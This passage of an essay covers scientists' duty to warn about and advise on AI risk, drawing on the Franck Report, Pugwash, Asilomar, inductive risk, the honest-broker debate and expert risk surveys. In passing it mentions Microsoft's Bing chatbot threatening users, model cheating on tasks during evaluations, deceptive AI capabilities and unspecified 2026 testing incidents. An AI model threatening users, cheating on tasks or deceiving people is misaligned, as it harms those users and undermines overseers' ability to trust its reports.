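Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) argue in *Dead Zone of Accountability* that machine-learning researchers cannot leave the social consequences of their work entirely to people with the right training. Many researchers would disagree and say that their job is to build models that do well on standard tests. The paper focuses on "social claims", which are statements in research papers about what a method will do for people outside the laboratory. Some papers on facial recognition, for instance, described the technology as convenient or close to human performance. Police later arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, because of a facial recognition error. Kou and colleagues argue that researchers gain funding and influence from such claims, while nobody holds them to account if the benefits fail to appear. They don't expect computer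 scientists to become social scientists, but they think researchers can do a lot without going that far. They also think that deleting the claims from papers would not remove researchers' responsibility, since reviewers and funders would still assume that the work was useful.

Kou and colleagues take their idea of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. A person is accountable if they must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them, and may face consequences. A company that sells a faulty product can end up in court, but a research community that oversells a method faces no comparable forum. They concede that nobody can yet trace a particular injury to a single claim in a paper. This is a serious difficulty, because without that link a forum would have trouble judging anyone fairly.

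Their argument does help with a gap in the argument from role. The idea of a public trust fits a university scientist on a government grant better than a researcher at a frontier AI company, who has a contract with an employer but not with the public. But a company researcher who announces that a model will cure diseases is asking for the public's trust, and is making a claim that goes well beyond test scores. It would be odd if the same researcher could then decline to discuss the risks because they were outside the job.

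### Warning and deciding

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb thought that having built it gave them a right to help determine its use, and not only to warn about it, according to the US Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*. Their view is understandable, but none of the three arguments supports it. If I know of a danger to you, I should tell you, but you may then accept a risk that I would refuse. If I created the danger, I have a reason to help you deal with it, but that is hardly a reason for you to let me choose. A position of trust can include the power to decide, as a judge's does, but only if somebody with the authority to grant that power has done so.

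Chehadé (2024), in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*, wants a small group of independent AI scientists to go well beyond speaking out and write the framework for AI rules. Companies would adopt it voluntarily, and governments would base legislation on it only where necessary. He thinks that governments move too slowly to write good rules themselves and that companies are too interested in profit. He calls this a proven approach and cites nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA among his examples. In both cases there is a good record of what the scientists asked for and what governments did.

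### The Franck Report

In June 1945 seven scientists at the University of Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a secret report to the US government on the bomb they were helping to build. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) combined the arguments from knowledge and causation. The scientists said they belonged to a small group who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind. They also said that scientists could no longer disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, because this discovery was so much more dangerous than earlier ones. They said they did not presume to speak with authority on national and international policy, though most of what followed was about policy.

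They asked the government not to make a surprise attack on Japan, but to demonstrate the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. If Japan still would not surrender, they said, the United States could use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and of the American public. Their reasons were largely strategic. They wanted an international agreement that would ration uranium ore or track every pound of it, and they thought no country would trust the United States to keep such an agreement after it had secretly built the bomb and suddenly dropped it. If the government considered an agreement unlikely, they advised it to delay even the demonstration, so that the arms race would start later.

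Franck's group was too late, because the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials who advised President Truman on the bomb, had already recommended an attack without warning. The Secretary of War had told Truman so on 6 June, five days before the date on the group's report. The committee had also rejected a demonstration because members feared that the bomb might fail, or that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area. Its scientific panel of Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi then disagreed with Franck's group. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported that scientists' opinions were not unanimous, and that they themselves could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They, too, disclaimed any "special competence" in the political, social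 and military problems. On 21 June the committee sided with its panel.

Two groups of distinguished scientists, with much the same technical knowledge, each disclaimed authority over policy and then gave opposite advice about it. A government that wanted to follow the scientists' advice would have had to choose between the two groups. They disagreed about whether a demonstration would move the Japanese leadership and whether using the bomb would help or harm later diplomacy, and their knowledge of physics could not settle either question.

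The forecasts of Franck's group are a fair test of how far technical knowledge reaches. They were good on matters that depended on physics and industry, but bad on public opinion. The group thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The scientists were also certain that the American people, once they understood the weapons, would support every attempt to make their use impossible. But over the following decades, American voters elected governments that built thousands more.

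The public could not correct them at the time because the report was secret. Military censors later inked out one of its sentences and changed "million" to "thousand" where the scientists had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb.

### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and the Pugwash conferences

By 1955 everyone knew about the hydrogen bomb, so scientists could appeal to the public directly. On 9 July the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a statement he had signed with ten scientists, including Albert Einstein, who had died in April. According to Pugwash's text of *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), they were speaking as human beings, not as members of any nation or creed. That sounds like a general responsibility in Douglas's sense. But they also relied on expertise, reporting that among the experts "the men who know most are the most gloomy". They were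 careful to report the experts' view that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, not that it would.

The signatories asked governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle all their disputes peacefully. They thought a ban on the bombs alone would fail, because countries at war would build them again, so mankind had to give up war and accept limits on national sovereignty. The eleven did not fully agree on this, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Hermann Muller added reservations in the footnotes. The signatories also made a much smaller request, that scientists hold a conference about the danger.

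No government gave up war, but the conference took place in July 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences have continued ever since. Participants came as individuals rather than government delegates, which allowed them to speak frankly, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*.

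Rethinking Security (2025) describes a 1962 Pugwash meeting at which American and Soviet scientists worked out the "black box" idea, which was to use sealed instruments to detect nuclear tests by their seismic waves. It says the meeting influenced the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. That is probably true, but the influence can't have been very direct. The treaty banned tests everywhere except underground, where seismic instruments are most useful for detecting them. Underground tests continued because the two governments could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. The Pugwash scientists may have made the negotiations easier, but governments did not adopt their technical solution.

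Von Hippel, a physicist who works on arms control, gives the public much of the credit. He argues that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. In 1954 an American nuclear test in the Pacific dropped radioactive fallout on a Japanese fishing boat, and a crew member died. A survey of baby teeth in St Louis later drew attention to the radioactive strontium that tests were spreading around the world. His other main example is missile defence. Scientists had long said that an enemy could easily defeat the American system, but Congress began to listen only after the Army decided to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities and residents objected. Meanwhile, American scientists who met Soviet colleagues after Pugwash meetings persuaded them that such systems would be counterproductive, and the Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders.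 The two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972.

These are a participant's examples, and most of them are successes, so they can't show how often the method fails. But the Franck Report fits the pattern, since the scientists behind it had excellent access to officials but no public support, and it didn't affect the decision. The suburban residents objected to having nuclear warheads next door, which was not the scientists' objection. Scientists may therefore get public support sooner if they don't wait for the public to share their exact reasons.

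Pugwash-style contacts worked best when scientists did what only they could do. In 1986 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov invited an American non-governmental group to check that the Soviet Union was keeping its promise to stop nuclear testing. American seismologists set up instruments 200 kilometres from the test site in Kazakhstan, and a congressman held up their first seismogram in the House of Representatives. The House voted that year to join the moratorium, but the Senate did not stop American tests until 1992.

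### Asilomar

Molecular biologists went further than the physicists and stopped some of their own experiments. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and colleagues published an open letter about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that somebody might accidentally transfer cancer-causing genes into a harmless microbe. They asked for a voluntary moratorium until scientists had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

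In February 1975 some 150 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide what should happen next with recombinant DNA research. Most were scientists, but company representatives and 16 journalists also attended (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. These had four levels, ranging from laboratory coats and no eating at the bench to air locks and showers on the way out. The statement also recommended that researchers use bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory for riskier work, and that a few experiments wait, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The participants admitted that their first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive", and they expected to revise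 them.

The US government adopted much of this, but only for the scientists it paid. The National Institutes of Health, which funds biomedical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar proposals on 23 June 1976. They applied to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies later also required the researchers they funded to comply (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Members of Congress proposed extending the rules to private industry, but no such law passed, and companies took part voluntarily.

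The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did pass a law. On the evening of the federal announcement, its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a hearing on experiments planned by Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and argued that everyone the research might affect should have a say. A local review board then met in public twice a week throughout the autumn, and scientists explained their plans to people with no training in biology. The ordinance of February 1977 went beyond the federal rules by adding regular inspections and a biohazards committee. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the local rules helped the industry to operate rather than holding it back.

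*Scientific slop*, an October 2026 critique of how researchers use generative AI, describes the Asilomar meeting as a conference of molecular biologists protecting their freedom to do research, with ethicists and the public on the margins. It notes that most of the restrictions were gone within a decade and blames competition. Competition may have played a part, but a more innocent explanation is that the rules were relaxed because the evidence was reassuring. Scientists have done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health, and the participants at Asilomar had said that the precautions should change as they learned more. The criticism about the public's small role is harder to answer, because the people of Cambridge, once they had a say, asked for inspections that federal rules did not require.

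Chehadé is therefore right that scientists wrote the first draft of the rules. But a funding agency made the draft a condition of its grants, and a city council passed a stricter version into law. His proposal would keep the scientists' draft but lose much of what made it effective, because it would bring in the government only as a last resort.

### How far AI resembles the bomb and recombinant DNA

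The comparison between AI developers and the biologists of 1974 holds best for the duty to warn. The people who build frontier models learn things that outsiders can't, as they did in the testing incidents of summer 2026. The risks fall partly on people who never agreed to them, and nobody can yet estimate those risks well. The biologists were in the same position. The comparison is a weaker guide to what should happen after the warning.

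Ownership is the most obvious difference. The US government owned the bomb project and kept a monopoly on the materials after the war. It also paid for much of the work on recombinant DNA. In both cases, officials who accepted the scientists' advice could act on it immediately by giving an order or attaching a condition to a grant. Private companies own the frontier models and can train them without a research grant. The recombinant DNA guidelines left the same gap because they did not bind private industry, but in AI private companies are doing the most advanced work.

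The commercial stakes are also much higher now than in 1974. Some money was at stake then, and Stanford applied for a patent on basic recombinant DNA techniques a few months after Berg's letter. But most of the scientists who stopped work risked little more than some delay and a rival publishing first. The biologists waited roughly seven months between the letter and the meeting. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares, and investors would notice a pause that long.

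With only about five companies at the frontier, a pause there would in principle need fewer signatures than Asilomar had participants. But a great many groups in several countries work just behind the frontier, and many of them will soon be able to do what only those five can do this year. The leading companies are also in rival states, which makes Pugwash a more useful precedent than Asilomar. Chehadé wants a Pugwash for AI, with no more than two dozen scientists, all free of commercial and geopolitical pressure. Such scientists might be hard to find, since most of the people who know the unreleased models work for the companies. But the original conferences were useful even though some participants were not free of such pressure. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who signed the manifesto and helped to found Pugwash, later said that a few Soviet participants had obviously come to push the party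 line.

The hardest difference to get around may be that AI models are easy to copy. Franck's group could propose tracking uranium because it is heavy, fairly rare and mined in known places. The biologists had a cleverer solution, which was to use bacteria that would die if they escaped. A trained AI model is a computer file, and nobody can recall the copies once its weights are public, so even an excellent warning then comes too late. Training a frontier model requires a great many specialised chips, though, and inspectors could count these much as Franck's group hoped to count pounds of uranium. A warning about AI is therefore worth most before a company trains a model or releases its weights, when few people outside the company know enough to give one.

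### A Hippocratic oath for scientists

Some people want scientists to swear an oath, as doctors do, that makes the duty explicit. The philosopher Karl Popper suggested this in 1968. His version for students had three parts: a responsibility to further the growth of knowledge, respect and loyalty towards teachers and colleagues, and an overriding loyalty to humanity. Rotblat, who had left the atomic bomb project on moral grounds, supported the idea of an oath in his Nobel Peace Prize speech in 1995. He later endorsed a student pledge not to use one's education for any purpose intended to harm people or the environment. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) found sixteen such oaths for scientists or engineers from the twentieth century.

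Rotblat wanted an oath mainly to make new scientists aware of their responsibilities. An oath would also strengthen the argument from role. A company researcher may say that she never accepted a public trust, but she could hardly say so after swearing an oath to the public. The biologist John Sulston, who proposed an oath in 2001, had the more practical aim of protecting scientists from employers who would prefer them to be less than truthful.

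Critics at an AAAS meeting in 2000 replied that an oath might make scientists look good without changing what they did, that opponents of a field such as stem cell research could use it to shut the field down, and that scientists would never agree on the words. The wording is a real problem because hardly anyone at an AI company intends to harm people, so a promise not to do intentional harm would rule out almost nothing, while a promise never to contribute to harm would rule out almost everything. An oath also would not have settled the argument of June 1945, since members of both Franck's group and Oppenheimer's panel could have sincerely sworn loyalty to humanity. Franck's group wanted to prevent an arms race, while Oppenheimer's panel wrote of an obligation to save American lives and thought that using the bomb might improve the prospects for peace.

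Medical regulators also back up doctors' oaths, because they can stop a doctor from practising. AI researchers need no licence, so no regulator can stop them by taking one away. Sulston's protection also lacks enforcement, because an employer can dismiss a researcher who cites an oath unless the law forbids it. If AI researchers do make a promise, it would be better to choose one that other people can check. A good candidate is in a code that David King, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, presented in 2007. It asks scientists not to mislead people about scientific matters or knowingly let others do so. A researcher who has seen an alarming test result and then reads her company's reassuring press release would know whether she was keeping that promise.

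## What scientific expertise can and cannot settle

People eventually ask scientists who warn of a danger what the government should do about it. Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI company tells a parliamentary committee to ban the release of models like hers because they could help someone make a biological weapon. She has trained such models for years. How much more should her opinion on a ban count than that of a nurse or a tax lawyer who has followed the news?

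That depends on which part of her recommendation the committee is weighing, since she may be an expert on one part but not on another. The recommendation combines a claim about what the model can do, a claim about how likely that capability is to lead to an attack, and a judgement that the risk is too high to accept.

### Capability, likelihood and acceptable risk

Technical expertise matters most in judging what a model can do. A researcher can ask the model for instructions, have a virologist check them and let another laboratory repeat the test. Specialists still make mistakes, and a test may not measure what its designers think it does. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a review which found that many tests of a model's harmlessness mostly measured its general capability. But other specialists found that problem, and a nurse or a lawyer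 would have had little to add.

The likelihood of an attack depends on much more than the model. Somebody has to want to make the weapon, and then has to obtain the materials and avoid infecting themselves or attracting the police. The researcher knows about the model, but a microbiologist or a detective may know more about the other factors. Her estimate of the likelihood deserves some extra weight, but much less than her test results do.

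The researcher's standing gives her no special authority on whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose everyone agreed that releasing the model would add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a deadly epidemic, and would also help doctors save several thousand lives a year. No experiment can show whether the benefit justifies the risk. The researcher may well have a wise opinion, since she has probably thought about the question for longer than most people, but her reasons are what would make it wise, and the committee can examine those for itself. A committee that bans the model simply because an expert said so is trusting her on all three points.

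### How sure is sure enough

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that scientists can't just supply the facts and leave every question of value to politicians. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A chemist should want much better evidence before declaring that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than a factory inspector needs to pass a batch of belt buckles. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in that form.

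The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, builds on Hempel's list of four possible outcomes. A scientist can accept a true hypothesis or reject a false one, which is what science aims for. She can also accept a false hypothesis or reject a true one, and somebody has to decide how bad each error would be.

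A government considering a rule against some danger from AI faces the same four outcomes. The danger is real with probability p. A needless rule causes a loss of C1, perhaps through lower sales and delayed products, and a danger that nobody prevents causes a loss of C2. For simplicity, we assume that the rule works perfectly and that a correct decision causes no loss.

| | The danger is real (probability p) | The danger is not real (probability 1 − p) |
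|---|---|---|
| Pass the rule | 0 | C1 |
| Do nothing | C2 | 0 |

On average, passing the rule costs (1 − p) × C1 and doing nothing costs p × C2. The rule is therefore the cheaper choice when p × C2 is greater than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to:

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If missing the danger and passing a needless rule are equally bad, the government should regulate when the danger is more than 50 per cent likely. If missing the danger would be 99 times worse, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent.

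Two scientists can read the same studies, agree that the danger is 10 per cent likely, and still disagree about the rule. One thinks that missing a real danger would be four times as bad as imposing a needless rule. She would therefore support the rule only if the danger were more than 20 per cent likely, so she opposes it. The other thinks it would be 19 times as bad, which lowers his threshold to 5 per cent, so he supports the rule. Neither has made a scientific error, and a new study would lead them to agree about the rule only if it moved their estimate above 20 per cent or below 5.

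Rules impose a burden even when the danger is real, and they often work badly. If a rule imposes a burden of C1 whether or not the danger is real, and prevents only half the harm, the government should pass it when p is greater than 2 × C1/C2. In the 99-to-1 case, that threshold is about 2 per cent rather than 1. So two people who agree about the danger and the stakes can still disagree about a bill if one of them expects companies to get round it.

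The formula also gives odd results when the danger is human extinction. Someone who treats extinction as infinitely bad gets a threshold of zero, and would have to support any effective rule against any imaginable danger. Most people who worry about extinction want some evidence that a danger is more than imaginable. They also have to count the lives that might be lost if a needless rule delayed a medicine.

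### Reporting only the probability

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report that the probability is 10 per cent and let the government decide about C1 and C2. Rudner had anticipated this, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 10 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10 per cent. That is true but not a very strong answer, because she can report a range wide enough that she is unlikely to be wrong.

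Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion on practical grounds. An adviser has to put results into a form policymakers can use. If a government form offers only "low", "medium" and "high", an adviser with a borderline case has to choose which way to err.

Scientists also make choices of this kind much earlier, where no politician will see them. Douglas describes studies in which researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for signs of cancer. Toxicologists evaluated the slides three separate times over 12 years and disagreed about some of them. Repeating the work with a better method would have cost millions of dollars. Calling a doubtful slide malignant makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose, and calling it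 benign makes them more likely to permit a harmful one. Evaluators of AI models face the same choice when they can't tell from a transcript whether a model cheated on a task or just misunderstood it.

Douglas, in *Values in Science*, says that when scientists interpret evidence, their ethical values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not count as evidence themselves. Otherwise a toxicologist could call a slide malignant because he dislikes the chemical industry. Nobody can observe his reasoning directly, but Douglas suggests watching how he responds to new evidence. If none of it ever changes his mind, he is probably treating his values as evidence.

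### The honest broker

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr thinks Douglas still gives scientists too much latitude. In *The Myth of Objective Scientists*, a 2011 review of her book, he discusses her example of an air pollutant that is correlated with deaths from lung disease, although nobody has shown that it causes them. Douglas says that if the pollutant is cheap to control, a scientist may responsibly suggest that the evidence is enough to say it contributes to the deaths. Pielke objects that the desired policy then shapes the account of the facts. He thinks the scientist should explain what she knows and how uncertain it is, and say openly if she is also recommending a policy.

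Pielke's argument is stronger. A minister who hears only that the evidence is "sufficient" can't tell whether it is strong or only strong enough to justify cheap filters. The minister may also want to use the same finding later for a much more expensive decision.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Pielke describes four roles for scientists, using the example of a visitor who asks where to eat. A pure scientist offers research on nutrition. A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as where to find the nearest vegan restaurant. An issue advocate argues for a particular restaurant. An honest broker describes all the restaurants and leaves the choice to the visitor. For frontier AI, an honest broker might describe the likely effects of a ban, a licence, compulsory testing, stricter liability and doing nothing.

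Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, calls open advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy. He objects to what he calls stealth advocacy, in which an expert presents a personal preference as if science required it. A researcher who says "the science shows" that governments must license large models is doing this, because no scientific result can show that. Pielke also thinks one person can rarely act as an honest broker on a contested subject and a committee will usually do it better.

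Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relation between science and politics, doubts that anyone can be as neutral as this role requires. In *Speaking Honestly to Power*, her review of Pielke's book for *American Scientist*, Jasanoff (2008) argues that values already shape which information people collect and how they classify it. She also thinks that experts sometimes serve the public better by narrowing the options. In 1984, Britain's Warnock Commission recommended allowing research on human embryos only up to 14 days old. This compromise gave researchers and the public a limit that most could accept, whereas offering more options might have prolonged the argument.

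An adviser who tries to stay neutral still affects the decision by what she leaves out. Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, imagines a government planning a new flood barrier for London. Which barriers engineers consider will depend on how high scientists say the sea might rise. If the scientists mention only the rises they are confident about, nobody may design a barrier for anything worse. Similarly, an adviser on AI who reports only harms that have already happened is in effect telling the government to plan for nothing new, though she may feel she is being cautious.

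Honest brokers can answer much of this objection by saying which possibilities they left out and why, though not all of it, because no list can be complete. Jasanoff herself wants more honest brokers, provided they are as open about the limits of their knowledge as about the policy options.

### Whether to wait for evidence

The same disagreement has become a dispute about when to pass AI laws. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill, and said that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of ordinary computer systems. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen colleagues argued more narrowly that the evidence should meet a high standard before policymakers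 adopt "highly committal" policies.

Waiting to regulate has some merit. A premature ban can do lasting damage that nobody notices, because people rarely campaign for a product that never existed. A rule aimed at the wrong danger also uses up money and attention that a later, better rule will need.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to measure, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and its record was one reason engineers neglected the warnings. Industries have also exploited demands for more evidence. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

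Casper and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to pass process rules now, since these produce the missing information. Their fifteen suggestions include registering frontier models with the government, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025, before California's frontier AI law took effect, the United States fully met only one of the fifteen, by having a government institute for AI.

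The formula above helps explain why this argument is persuasive. A needless process rule mostly creates some paperwork, so C1 is small and even a fairly unlikely danger can justify the rule. The information it produces then improves the estimate of p for later, more consequential decisions. Companies may also have to be compelled to produce this information, because lawyers commonly advise them not to write down dangers in their products. Such documents could help the other side in court.

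One worry is that process rules will lead to substantive ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this will happen only if the new information persuades policymakers. That is a little too optimistic, since an agency with staff and a budget may look for more to do regardless of what the information shows. Still, the possibility that policymakers will act on the information is a poor reason to keep it from them.

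They also complain that five of the seventeen researchers who asked for a high standard of evidence had industry affiliations that their article did not disclose. A general note about unlisted affiliations among some authors was later added to the article. This is a fair criticism of the disclosure, but it doesn't refute the article's argument, which was milder than Casado's. The seventeen also wanted incident reporting and monitoring, although they did not say what regulators should do. The two groups of researchers therefore agree that governments need better evidence, and differ mostly over whether the law should make companies supply it.

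Anthropic's testing incidents came to light only because the company looked for them, which supports Casper and colleagues on that point. A company that doesn't search has nothing to report, so a government that waits for voluntary evidence lets companies decide how much evidence there will be.

### How far apart AI scientists are

Better evidence may not settle the argument about extreme risks soon, because the people who know the technology best disagree sharply. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on AI. In 2023 Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). That year he and Hinton signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics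 and nuclear war. LeCun did not sign it, and in 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea that AI threatens humanity was "complete B.S."

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against. This is a serious objection to precise numbers. But a government that does nothing about the danger is treating it as unlikely enough to ignore, and no past cases support that judgment either.

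AI scientists' estimates of catastrophic risk vary widely. In 2023 researchers surveyed 2,778 AI scientists and asked about half of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer among the 1,321 who responded to this question was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the survey ran again in 2024, but its organiser had not published the results by October 2025.

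The gap between the median and the mean matters for policy because, with a threshold of 10 per cent, only the mean would justify a rule. A government that trusted all 1,321 respondents equally should use the mean, because it gives each answer the same weight. But the government might have good reasons not to trust them all equally.

A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covered nearer and broader harms. In late 2025, 272 AI experts assessed 24 kinds of risk over the following five years. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest average estimate was 21.5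 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The experts still put five risks above 10 per cent even with practical safeguards in place.

These figures are alarming, but the study defines "catastrophic" broadly. The term includes more than a million deaths, but also financial losses of more than $100 billion, which a single very bad hurricane can cause. Saeri and colleagues warn that the levels of harm may not be equivalent, and that their numbers summarise expert beliefs rather than measured frequencies. The study can't be compared directly with the 2023 survey, and it doesn't show that experts have become more worried about extinction.

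Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard began, a self-selected audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Its mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, three times that of the researchers. Anyone who quotes "what experts think" about AI risk should therefore say which experts, how they were chosen and exactly what question they answered.

Inductive risk explains why two scientists with the same evidence can disagree about policy, but it doesn't explain most of this disagreement. Two people who put the danger at 20 per cent and 0.1 per cent could agree completely about how bad each mistake would be and still want opposite laws. They disagree about how likely the danger is, a question that AI scientists' training only partly helps them answer.

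### A scientific consensus through NeurIPS

To address disagreement among scientists, Bommasani (2025) proposes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that NeurIPS, the largest and best-known AI research conference, should lead the work of building consensus. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in person in 2024. He argues that many institutions produce evidence about AI, and that the International AI Safety Report summarises it well, but that none has an established process for turning that evidence into agreement among scientists.

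His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate experts for the panel, and a bureau selects authors for their expertise and for balance between regions and disciplines. The authors reach conclusions by discussion rather than by vote. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical ranges. Governments then review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. The IPCC aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, which is close to Pielke's honest broker.

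Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS start small, with a permanent working group, a special track for papers that compare conflicting evidence, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after. He proposes two first topics. One is which tests of AI models are trustworthy, since the EU's AI Act already requires "state of the art" evaluations but there is no agreement on what those are. The other is how to decide which models a law should cover, since researchers disagree about measures such as the amount of computing used in training.

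Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy is none of NeurIPS's business. He answers that the conference already accepts policy papers, and that he has chosen questions that depend heavily on technical expertise and left out whether regulation is a good idea. He expects others to object that AI researchers disagree too deeply. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that people who can't agree about a risk may still agree on how to measure it.

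Both answers are reasonable for the topics he chose, which mostly concern what models can do and how to measure it. The proposal would be less useful for extreme risks. Bommasani acknowledges that AI experts disagree most about these risks, and that critics say the IPCC's search for agreement leads it to play down extreme possibilities. A consensus report might therefore cover testing methods in detail but barely address the dangers that make the tests seem urgent.

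Independence is the other difficulty. Bommasani notes that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding and that company staff are prominent among its leaders and attendees. He thinks its existing conflict-of-interest rules could handle this. But those rules exist to stop researchers from reviewing their friends' papers, and it is far from clear that they would work when the conflict involves a whole industry. The United Nations has since created its own scientific panel on AI, inspired by the IPCC, which could in principle do the same job while depending less on the companies.

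### Whether advocacy costs scientists trust

Many scientists avoid policy because they fear that taking sides will make people stop believing them. Roussos traces a version of this concern to the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who argued in 1898 that science can guide a democracy only if the public trusts it, and that the public will trust scientists only if they seek nothing but the truth.

For *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed each of 1,235 American adults one of six versions of a social media post by a fictional climate scientist. The versions ranged from a plain report of a research finding to support for a specific policy. Participants found the scientist about equally credible in five of the six, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility fell only when he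 recommended building more nuclear power stations. None of the versions significantly changed trust in climate scientists generally. Perhaps people objected to nuclear power rather than to advocacy, in which case the credibility a scientist loses by speaking out depends on how popular the proposal is.

Floyd Zhang found a much larger effect in an experiment on party politics. The journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and Zhang told a random selection of more than 4,000 Americans about it. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023) reports that the news greatly reduced trust in the journal among Donald Trump's supporters. They became less willing to read its articles on vaccines, and their trust in scientists in general fell. Biden's supporters hardly changed their views, and there was little sign that the endorsement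 changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

The two results are compatible. Kotcher's scientist supported a policy in his own field, whereas *Nature* endorsed a candidate. An AI researcher who argues for compulsory testing is closer to the first case, particularly while politicians in both American parties support some rules for frontier AI. Endorsing a candidate would probably do more damage and might gain her almost nothing. But one post by an invented scientist is a mild test, and years of campaigning by a real one might have a different effect.

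AI scientists may also start with less trust. A 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus* by researchers linked to the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because of worries about unintended consequences. Opinions of AI scientists were also less divided along party lines. If the public mainly doubts that AI scientists are careful enough, a researcher may gain trust by asking for more caution. Jamieson and McNutt, in *Safeguarding the Norms and Values of Science*, observe that the signatories' credentials made the 2023 warning about extinction more credible. Their technical reputations helped the warning even though it was partly a judgement about what governments should prioritise.

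### Who else should share the decision

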